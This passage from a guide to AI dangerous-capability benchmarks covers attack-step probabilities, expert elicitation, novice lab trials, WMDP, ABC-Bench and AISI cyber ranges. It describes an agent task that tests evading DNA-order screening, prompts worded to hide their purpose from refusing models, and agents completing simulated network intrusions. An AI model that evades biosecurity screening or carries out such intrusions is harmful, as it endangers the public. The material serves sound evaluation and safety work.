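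A score on one step toward a harm may not be a good substitute for scores on the steps a benchmark leaves out. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a path to chemical or biological misuse into what a model knows, how well its refusals hold up against a persistent attacker, and how usable its answers are once it complies. Across 12 commercial models, the three scores were only loosely related, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their refusals held up. *FUSE* also stops short of measuring the harm itself, because it excludes anything that happens in a laboratory.

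### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, the attacker must succeed at all of them, and each has a 0.8 chance of success. The chance of completing the attack is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If one step, such as taking administrator control, is much harder and has only a 0.05 chance of success, the chance of completing the attack falls to about 0.02. The following table shows the effect of AI help with different steps of this harder attack.

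| What AI changes | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 |
| One easy step goes from 0.8 to 1 | 0.026 |
| All four easy steps go from 0.8 to 1 | 0.050 |
| The hard step goes from 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.041 |
| The hard step goes from 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.33 |

Raising the probability of one step from *p* to *q* multiplies the overall probability by *q*/*p*. Since *q* can't exceed 1, this factor is at most 1/*p*, which is 1.25 for a step at 0.8 and 20 for a step at 0.05.

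A large gain on a benchmark can therefore be less alarming than a small one, depending on which step toward the harm the tasks match. A model that improves from 80% to 100% on tasks that match an easy step has saturated the benchmark but raised the risk by at most a quarter. Improving from 5% to 10% on the bottleneck doubles the risk, although a difference that small could easily be mistaken for noise.

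The chance that one attack succeeds is also only part of the risk. Murray and colleagues calculate expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If a model leaves that chance at 0.02 but persuades ten times as many people to try, the expected damage still goes up tenfold, and no benchmark of attack skill would measure the increase.

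### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The five-step calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker who is good at one step tends to be good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 95% of the time, while the other half succeed 65% of the time. The average at every step is still 80%, and multiplying the averages still gives 33%. But the skilled half complete the attack 77% of the time and the unskilled half 12%, so the overall success rate is about 44%. Dependence can also lower the total. An attacker who gets in by a quick and noisy method may have alerted the defenders, which makes every later step harder.

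Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds if each one is measured given that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Benchmarks rarely provide such numbers, because they usually start each task in a clean environment. Jackson and colleagues point out that some simpler models of cyber risk also treat their factors as independent or only weakly related.

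A second problem is that attackers can retry. At a chance of 0.02 per firm, a gang that attacks 50 firms has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. An attacker may also be able to retry a single step. With 20 unnoticed tries at the hard step, the chance of getting past it rises from 0.05 to 0.64, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.02 to 0.26. Whether that many tries is realistic depends on the step. Sending another email is free, while a failed laboratory procedure may take a week and use up the last of the materials. Retrying also doesn't help someone who fails for the same reason every time.

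Suppose the attacker could also get past this step by trying to buy an administrator's password, which works half the time, instead of taking administrator control by skill. If the attacker can try both and the two are independent, the chance of getting past the step is 0.05 + 0.5 − (0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.53, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 0.22. The step was a bottleneck only for attackers who relied on their own skill. Murray and colleagues allow for this by marking each group of techniques as AND (the attacker needs all of them), OR (any one will do, and the attacker can try them all) or CHOICE (any one will do, but the attacker can try only one).

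Retries and alternative routes raise an actor's overall chance of success above the product of the step probabilities, often by a factor of ten or more. Skills shared across steps also raise it, but by less. A tiny product should therefore not reassure anyone until someone has checked how many attempts the actor gets and whether the actor can get around the hard step.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

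All of these calculations need a number for each step, and no benchmark provides one directly. A model that solves 55% of a set of puzzles does not give its user a 55% chance of breaking into a company. Researchers at SaferAI and elsewhere have tried to get these numbers by asking experts what a given score implies.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which experts used benchmark tasks to estimate the risk at one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has to create and deploy malware against a company in the S&P 500. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that records the fastest human team's time on each. Those times ranged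 from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five tasks. For each task, the experts supposed that it was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve, then estimated the group's chance of success again. They had 15 minutes for each estimate, including time to discuss and revise it.

On average, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. These averages come from very few people, since only seven of the twenty experts invited answered every question, and the researchers removed answers from two who had misread what was asked.

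The averages also hide a disagreement between the two groups the experts worked in. On the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55 to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. So one group took the benchmark result to mean that the criminals' chances had more than doubled, and the other that they had risen by about a third. The first group reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second argued that malware work is messier than the puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Discussion seems to have widened the gap, since one member of the first group answered 40% before it and 55% afterwards.

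The experts kept asking how strong the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. A capability claim should specify these details, but the scenario had left them out. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the question meant, which better wording could fix. The rest was about whether solving puzzles resembles writing malware, and the researchers concluded that more puzzles would not settle that. They recommended tests that are closer to the real step, such as measuring what people achieve with and without AI.

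Murray and colleagues later extended the method to all nine cyber pathways. They considered two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for scoring. That left Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They set a no-AI baseline for every factor from published data, then asked experts how the factor would change with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals.

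Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single pathway, ransomware against small firms, with a range and reasons for every estimate. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed. For the other eight pathways, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and had one human specialist check for implausible answers.

Humans and the language model both estimated only one pathway. On that pathway, their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

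The humans also disagreed with each other, again mostly about quantities. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every difficulty level.

The results showed more expected damage with the AI of late 2025 than without it for seven of the nine pathways, and less for the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation for the decreases was that current tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which may be true. But the researchers also found that the model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. At least part of the drop therefore seems to come from the method. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

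A more basic problem with the link to benchmarks is that the biggest increase at that level of AI was for phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark tests deception or persuasion. The language model's explanation was that AI can already write personal emails and research their recipients. It evidently relied on its general knowledge of AI and made little use of the benchmark score. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked a benchmark for social engineering and had to extrapolate.

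They also acknowledge that defenders in their models don't respond to the new attacks, that each step either succeeds or fails outright, and that the records behind the baselines describe successful attacks much better than failed ones. Jackson and colleagues object more broadly that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

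The usual reply is that numbers make an assessment easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses stay flat, someone will have to explain why. That is fair, but as long as the models leave out defenders, "the defenders adapted" could excuse a failed prediction. For a benchmark designer, the dollar totals are probably the least useful part of this work. The list of steps is more useful, and so is the record of where experts disagree about what a score means, because it shows which experiments are worth funding.

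### A trial with real novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

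The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research as a stand-in. The main endpoint was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes among 153 people are too few by themselves to tell whether AI access was a moderate benefit or a moderate hindrance.

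Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is above 1. The AI group also got further before failing, with more of them succeeding on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

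So the trial does not rule out that AI helped. It is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 tripled novices' success, but they could still have doubled it. The trial was designed to detect a rise in the success rate from about 19% to 40%. At the actual success rates, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results for individual steps are more informative for anyone drawing a pathway. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, though even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Growing cells was one of the easier tasks. Most people who failed the sequence failed at assembling the DNA or producing the virus, where AI helped little or not at all. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As in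 the second row of the arithmetic table, AI improved a step that already had a success rate of 0.55, while success rates hardly changed on the steps where most people failed.

The experts misjudged which step would limit success. They expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated overall success. They predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the second figure was about five times too high. These errors matter for the cyber models too, because those models rely on the same kind of judgement and nobody has been able to run an equivalent trial.

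### Why novices can write the protocol and still fail

A study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) seems to point the other way. People without the relevant expertise wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

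Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but the result was 4.7 times the odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times as many. If 40% of the internet group did, the figure for the AI group would be 76%, less than twice as many. 4.7 times the odds means nearly five times as many people only when success is rare. The effect is large and well established in any of these cases.

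It is also compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because writing a protocol is a separate step from carrying it out. Suppose 40% of people can write a feasible protocol alone and 76% can with AI, and one in ten of those with a feasible protocol can carry it out successfully in the lab. Then 4% complete the job without AI and 7.6% with it. In groups the size of those in the trial, that would be about three successes without AI and six with it, a difference usually too small to distinguish from chance. The true gain might well be smaller, since people who could write the protocol only with help are perhaps the least likely to carry it out.

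A novice in a laboratory may not even need a written protocol. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Someone who learns a procedure by watching it can do without written instructions, so improving those instructions doesn't help them much.

The AI Security Institute's report also mentions internal studies in which novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Measuring how much the model helped would require the success rate of similar people without it. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence that the model helped, because determined people probably ask more questions and also do better work. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant link of this kind in the cell-growing task.

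Hong and colleagues chose their language models partly for their high scores on written biology benchmarks, and noted that frontier models beat experts on such tests. Yet the models did little to raise the novices' completion rate. One explanation they offered is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Another is that participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. The British study suggests that the first explanation is incomplete, since untrained people got usable protocols from the models.

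A high score on a written test is decent evidence that a novice could get a good plan, but much weaker evidence that they could carry it out. A low score can be more informative. If a model with its safeguards off and skilled people prompting it still can't produce a workable plan, and no easier source for one exists, a novice is unlikely to get the missing step from that model. In this way, the wrong DNA sequences of mid-2025 limited what participants could achieve. A later model could remove that obstacle even if participants' manual skills didn't improve.

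## What form should the tasks take?

A designer can test the same step of the harm pathway in very different ways. Suppose the step is taking administrator control of an office network. The AI system could pick the right technique from four options, name it without seeing any options, write a plan for the whole intrusion, break into one prepared machine, attack a simulated company, or advise an IT support worker who carries out the attack. These tests are listed roughly from cheapest to most realistic.

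| Form | What the system receives | What it returns | Time a person needs for one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question and a few possible answers | A letter | Minutes |
| Short answer | A question | A phrase or a paragraph | Minutes |
| Long-form instructions | A goal | A plan of several pages | Several hours |
| Agent task | A goal, files and software tools | A program, a design or a hidden piece of text | Minutes to hours |
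| Simulated environment | A goal and access to a set of machines | Machines in a changed state | Days |
| Trial with people | Whatever the participants ask | Advice that the participants act on | Hours to weeks |

The forms lower in the table are closer to the harm, but each item takes more resources, so a designer can include fewer of them. A test with one simulated network therefore depends heavily on that network's setup, whereas one badly written question hardly matters in a test with 1,000 questions.

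### Multiple choice

The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Developing the set cost over $200,000, or about $48 a question, but running it costs very little because a program only has to compare letters with an answer key.

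Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. WMDP is therefore most useful for ruling out a capability.

Another problem with high scores is that the options give some answers away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When three language models saw the options without the questions, all three picked the right answer to the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. Independent random guessing would have led all three to the right answer on about 20. Some of the 405 may be decent questions, because a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the one true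 statement among four. Still, removing them lowered the score of the paper's own baseline model from 53% to 43%.

Low scores can also be misleading. The revised version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 69% on WMDP's chemistry questions, while SciGuard, a safety system built around GPT-4, scored 43%. The instructions in that test were to answer at random whenever a question might involve something hazardous, so the lower score reflects refusals rather than a loss of chemistry knowledge.

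WMDP has also become much less useful for telling models apart. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, scores of 86.4% and 86.3% on the biology questions, with a margin of error of about two points. A designer today would use WMDP mainly to check whether an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model has worked.

### Short answers and harder questions

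The simplest fix is to remove the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues partly did this by showing the model only the question, then measuring how likely it was to produce each of the four answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, scored 72% on the original biology questions and 46% in this version, though the two sets differ slightly because some questions make no sense without their options. Even in this version, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones.

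In a true short-answer test, the model has to produce the answer itself, which supports a stronger inference about what it can recall or work out unaided. However, grading takes more work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using language models to grade such answers against expert-written rubrics (lists of scoring points), and calibrating those models with scores from human experts.

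A designer can also keep fixed answers and ask harder questions. Götting and colleagues did this in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers troubleshooting in virology labs. O'Brien and colleagues classify it as a challenging multiple-choice test that combines text and images. According to Liu and colleagues, language models outperform human experts on it.

Help with troubleshooting is closer to what a struggling novice needs than textbook facts are. But in a troubleshooting test, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant picture and described the problem in technical terms. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, many participants with AI never uploaded a photograph. A high score on the virology test shows that a model can answer a well-posed question about a failed experiment, but a novice may never ask such a question.

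### Long-form instructions

Short questions also leave out planning. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a format AISI developed to include it. The model receives a goal and returns step-by-step instructions, usually more than 3,000 tokens long, about ten times the length of a short answer. They expect a perfect answer would take a human expert several hours.

In the published example, which is harmless, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without the change spreading to other plants. A good answer identifies the enzyme that the pesticide disables, proposes putting a resistant version into the part of the plant's DNA that pollen doesn't normally carry, and explains how to do this in a laboratory and what to try if it fails.

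A language model grades the plan from 0 to 10, and Pencharz and colleagues count a plan as feasible if it scores at least 5. To reach any level, a plan must meet the requirements of every level below it, so a plan that omits one early component can get 2 however good the rest is. The grader therefore also gives a separate score for the useful parts.

Pencharz and colleagues ran each model alone, with web search, and with a hand-picked set of scientific papers. This helps separate what a model knows from what it can do with good sources. The papers raised the success score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 30%. OpenAI's o1-preview gained little from them, but it already did best, and the grader judged 86% of its plans feasible.

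These tasks are easy to run but take a lot of work to write. The rubric has to list every valid route to the goal, or the grader will mark down a good plan that uses an unlisted route. Little of this work carries over to the next task. Grading is also hard to get right, as human experts downgraded more than 70% of the supposedly feasible plans they checked. Because real laboratory work also involves trial and error, Pencharz and colleagues are unsure whether their tasks can stand in for studies in which people carry out the work.

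### Agent tasks: the case of ABC-Bench

In an agent task, the system gets a goal and tools, and the grader examines what the system produced. Capture-the-flag puzzles are agent tasks. In biology, the most complete recent example is ABC-Bench (Liu et al., 2026).

They began with seven principles for benchmarks of this kind. The tasks should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, without revealing dangerous information. They should test models as agents with realistic tools, sample a range of abilities, and correspond to steps along one path to harm. Scoring should be objective and reproducible, preferably done by a program, and fast enough to keep up with new models. Finally, the benchmark should include a precisely specified human baseline, the measured performance of particular people on the same tasks.

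ABC-Bench has three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent receives a DNA sequence and must divide it into short pieces that a company could manufacture and a laboratory could join. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes an inexpensive laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent could get a sequence past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for this task for safety reasons.

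A program scores each submission against several criteria and gives partial credit for each one met. For the robot task, these include whether the quantities are right and whether the robot moves the right liquids. Partial credit helps distinguish weak systems from each other, but a design can meet most of the criteria and still be useless in a laboratory.

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. The table gives mean scores, where 1 is perfect, and shows refusal rates of 10% or more.

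| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52% refused) | No score (90% refused) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50% refused) | No score (all refused) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58% refused) | No score (all refused) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28% refused) | No score (all refused) | 0.73 (10% refused) |
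| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

According to the paper's summary, every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but the published scores for Screening Evasion support this for only four of the eight models. The other four refused all or nearly all of the samples, although Liu and colleagues had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. The scores therefore don't show how capable those four models are at the task, but a developer could find out by testing a version of its model that doesn't refuse.

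Refusals also affect the reported scores, because Liu and colleagues left refused samples out of the averages. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design covers the 42% of samples it attempted. If it tended to refuse the harder ones, the score is too high.

The models did best on tasks with published protocols and worst on Screening Evasion, which has none. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods at an expert level but are weaker at solving new problems. The experts, by contrast, found the robot task about as hard as Screening Evasion, which gives the conclusion some support. With only three tasks, though, the difference could have other causes.

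Liu and colleagues then checked whether success on the robot task carries over to a laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a newer robot than the benchmark's. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the positions of the liquids, and passed back any error messages. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

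Few benchmarks have this kind of evidence, and the model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept getting error messages until the program ran. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The test DNA was also a sample that the kit's maker supplies to show that the kit works, so it was probably an easy case. The other two tasks have no laboratory check.

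### Simulated environments

A capture-the-flag task tests one or two skills at a time, but an attacker has to chain many together. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute had been adapting public puzzles but began building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it, the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It gets a standard set of hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so even a failed run shows how far the agent got.

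AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

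AISI concludes from this that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. It doesn't extend the conclusion to well-defended networks. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Ghanem had described defensive tools in early 2025 as part of AISI's approach to ranges, but AISI still listed hardened and monitored ranges as future work in this evaluation.

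A range can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. A designer could avoid this by starting some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already done. Those runs would also give the probability of success at each step, which benchmarks rarely provide.

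The harness also matters. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos got to the end. When the firm then gave the 15th-ranked model a purpose-built attack harness, that model matched Claude Mythos. The original ranking may fairly describe how the models perform unaided, but a criminal could also use such a harness.

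### Trials with people

Only a trial with human users measures uplift directly. Pencharz and colleagues call such a trial the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. Even the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues left the size of the effect unclear.

The results can also go out of date quickly. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave novices and more technical users eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The harder capture-the-flag tasks were still very difficult for both groups. RAND now reports that people with no security expertise can solve all of these tasks using an agent such as Claude Code. The original study tested people copying advice from a chat window, and its finding was no longer a good guide to what novices could do with AI once an agent could run the commands itself.

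AISI combines the forms to save time. It runs automated tests on every system, which takes a few days. If the results are worrying, it spends another week or two on manual work, such as looking closely at individual successes and failures. Full expert testing and trials with people can take several more weeks, so AISI keeps them for the most serious cases. The trials also show what level of capability is worth worrying about, and AISI can then use automated tests to check for it in later models.

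This arrangement fails if the cheap test gives a false "no", because nobody then runs the expensive one. The cheap test should therefore trigger the expensive one well below the level that would be dangerous. AISI considers it an open question how well the results of one stage predict those of the next.

### Choosing the items

After choosing a form, the designer needs items that cover the steps and skills in the claim, with more items where the bottleneck is. The cybersecurity part of WMDP concentrates on finding flaws and writing attacks because Li and colleagues considered this the hardest stage for human attackers. Coverage matters most when the result is a "no". AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that is poor in one may be dangerous in another.

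The number of items limits how precise the result can be. If a model solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 items, 10 points with 100, and 3 points with 1,000. These figures assume the items are independent. Fifty variants of one puzzle provide closer to one item's worth of information than fifty, which is one reason the International Network recommends diverse items.

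The tasks should also vary in difficulty, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, can't help to compare them. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks have four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. A designer who had left out the expert tasks because they were impossible would have had to build a new test within months. If the claim has a threshold, though, it makes sense to put many of the items close to it, where a small error could change the decision.

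The items should also be new to the model. Training on the test material, known as contamination, raises a model's score without improving its ability. Familiarity with the format can have a similar effect. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering out hazardous biology. Scores on the harder WMDP biology questions rose by about two percentage points. Both models had already seen many multiple-choice questions, so the effect might be larger in a model with less practice.

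The usual protection is to keep the questions or the answers private, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests were holding back research on reducing the risk. A compromise is to publish some items and hold back others of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much better on the public ones, it has probably seen them. Private questions also become less secret with use, because running a test on a company's servers means sending the questions to that company. Newly written items, like the recently disclosed browser flaws that OpenAI used to test Astra, avoid the problem for a while.

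### Harmless stand-ins

Designers often cannot test the dangerous step itself. A public list of questions about making a pathogen would help the people the benchmark is meant to guard against, and nobody should make the pathogen to check the answers. Designers therefore use harmless stand-ins, and each kind fails to capture some part of the real task.

WMDP uses three kinds of question as proxies for hazardous knowledge. Precursor questions cover what someone would need to understand before the hazardous part, such as published research. A model can master the precursor and still fail at the hazardous part. Neighbour questions come from the same field but stop short of the sensitive material. They may be easier than questions about that material, because more has been written about their topics. Component questions cover one part of a weapon, such as the mechanism that triggers a piece of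 malware. They don't test whether a model can put the parts together.

Practical tasks also use stand-ins. AISI's petunia and the gene-therapy virus in the trial by Hong and colleagues replace a dangerous organism with a safe one. The techniques may be much the same, but the participants work openly, in a proper laboratory, with supplies bought by someone else. Li and colleagues point out that someone making a chemical weapon would mostly have to do without a regulated laboratory and the large chemical suppliers, which makes the work much harder. Results from a well-equipped laboratory will therefore tend to overstate what such a person could do.

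The opposite error is possible if a developer has removed hazardous topics from a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this and lowered their models' WMDP scores with little effect on general knowledge. Stand-in tasks from ordinary biology would have made the filtered models look as capable as the unfiltered one.

For these reasons AISI wants evaluators to validate stand-ins with evidence and expert advice. Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish, so they could test whether the public questions were good stand-ins for them. They gave the withheld questions to two models, before and after applying a technique meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Each time, the models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones, at least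 for those two models. It doesn't show that either set predicts what someone could do with the answers.

### Specifying a human baseline

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a human baseline. AISI lists several choices that determine what a baseline means, including the participants' expertise, their time limit, whether they can use the internet, and whether they have an incentive to do well. Most of these choices should follow from the claim being tested. For example, the participants should be novices if the claim is about novices, and specialists if the claim is that a model can replace scarce specialists.

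Liu and colleagues recruited people with a doctorate in molecular or computational biology, a similar degree, or equivalent experience in industry. They also required at least a year of molecular biology or DNA cloning and two years of Python programming. The experts had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished. They could use the internet but not AI, and the researchers checked for AI use by reviewing screenshots and comparing the answers with AI output. The experts spent 175 hours in total, and each task has scores from 9 to 13 of them.

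The format may have lowered the experts' averages a lot, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An expert designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, but here the experts had to write a program, and several made coding errors despite their experience. The researchers also think the experts would have done better with feedback between tasks, and they recommend letting people use their usual tools in future.

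The experts' scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. According to the published percentiles, a score of 0.75 on Fragment Design is higher than the scores of seven of the twelve experts, and a perfect score is higher than those of eleven. These percentiles, the mean of 0.33 and the standard error of 0.12 are consistent with seven experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one scoring 1.00. If those were the scores, any model that scored above zero beat the median expert, but five of the twelve experts did about as well as several of the models, or better.

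The people and the models also took slightly different tests. The experts worked from an earlier prompt with more hints about method, which should have helped them. The researchers later changed the setup and scoring of the robot task, and gave the agents a copy of a manual that the experts had to find online. The baseline still has value, but a claim that models outperform experts should include the words "at writing programs for these tasks, within five hours".

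For the claim about model M and small office networks, a usable comparison group without AI might be 30 people who have worked in IT support but never in security. Each gets two days, free security software and a search engine without AI answers, and earns a flat fee plus a bonus for each network they take over. Someone reviews their screens to check that they didn't use AI. The group that works with M gets the same terms, including the bonus, because otherwise the study might partly measure how much harder people try when they are offered a bonus.

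## What should count as success, and which number should be reported?

Suppose an IT support worker using model M ends her second day able to read every file on the practice network, but not to create accounts or lock anyone out. The claim being tested is that people like her, using M, can take control of such networks in at least half of their attempts. A tester who expects M to be dangerous may count this as a success, while one who hopes to release M may not, even if both are honest. They need to have written a success criterion that settles the case before they saw what she did.

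### Writing the criterion in advance

The success criterion starts with an end state that a grader can check without judging how impressive the attempt was. For the office network, the testers could place a random code where only an administrator can read it and require the participant to submit it. The worker who can read every file but has no administrator rights would then fail, unless the testers mistakenly put the code where that worker could read it.

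The claim already sets the limits on time and cost at two working days and $300. A participant who hands in the code ten minutes late fails under the claim but clearly has the ability. If the testers record when each success happened and what it cost, they can also report how the result would change under a looser limit.

The criterion also has to list forbidden shortcuts, meaning routes to the end state that exist only because this is a test. Examples include copying the code from the scoring program and using a password that the testers left behind by mistake. Guessing a weak password that an office employee might have chosen is a legitimate attack, because a real intruder could do the same.

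Some errors should make the whole answer count as a failure. In a laboratory plan, one wrong temperature may kill the cells and make all the correct steps worthless. Which errors should count this way depends on the harm. An intruder who accidentally crashes a server may still be able to extort its owner, but the same crash should fail an AI agent whose job is to maintain the server.

A grader that checks only the end state can miss errors along the way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, because most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers used a language model to check full transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, against a list of rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong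 amount, and they could not have seen this from the final accuracy scores.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic applies a strict rule to simulated conversations, under which a model fails if any one of its responses is inappropriate. This makes sense when a user needs only one bad answer to do harm, but it makes longer conversations harder to pass, so the criterion has to fix the number of turns. If a model has a 1% chance of giving an inappropriate response at each turn, independently of the others, it fails about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones.

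Nobody can foresee every case, so it helps to try the criterion on a few attempts that won't count towards the result. If an unexpected case still turns up later, the testers can make a ruling, apply it to every attempt, and report the result with and without the ruling.

### All-or-nothing scoring, partial credit and milestones

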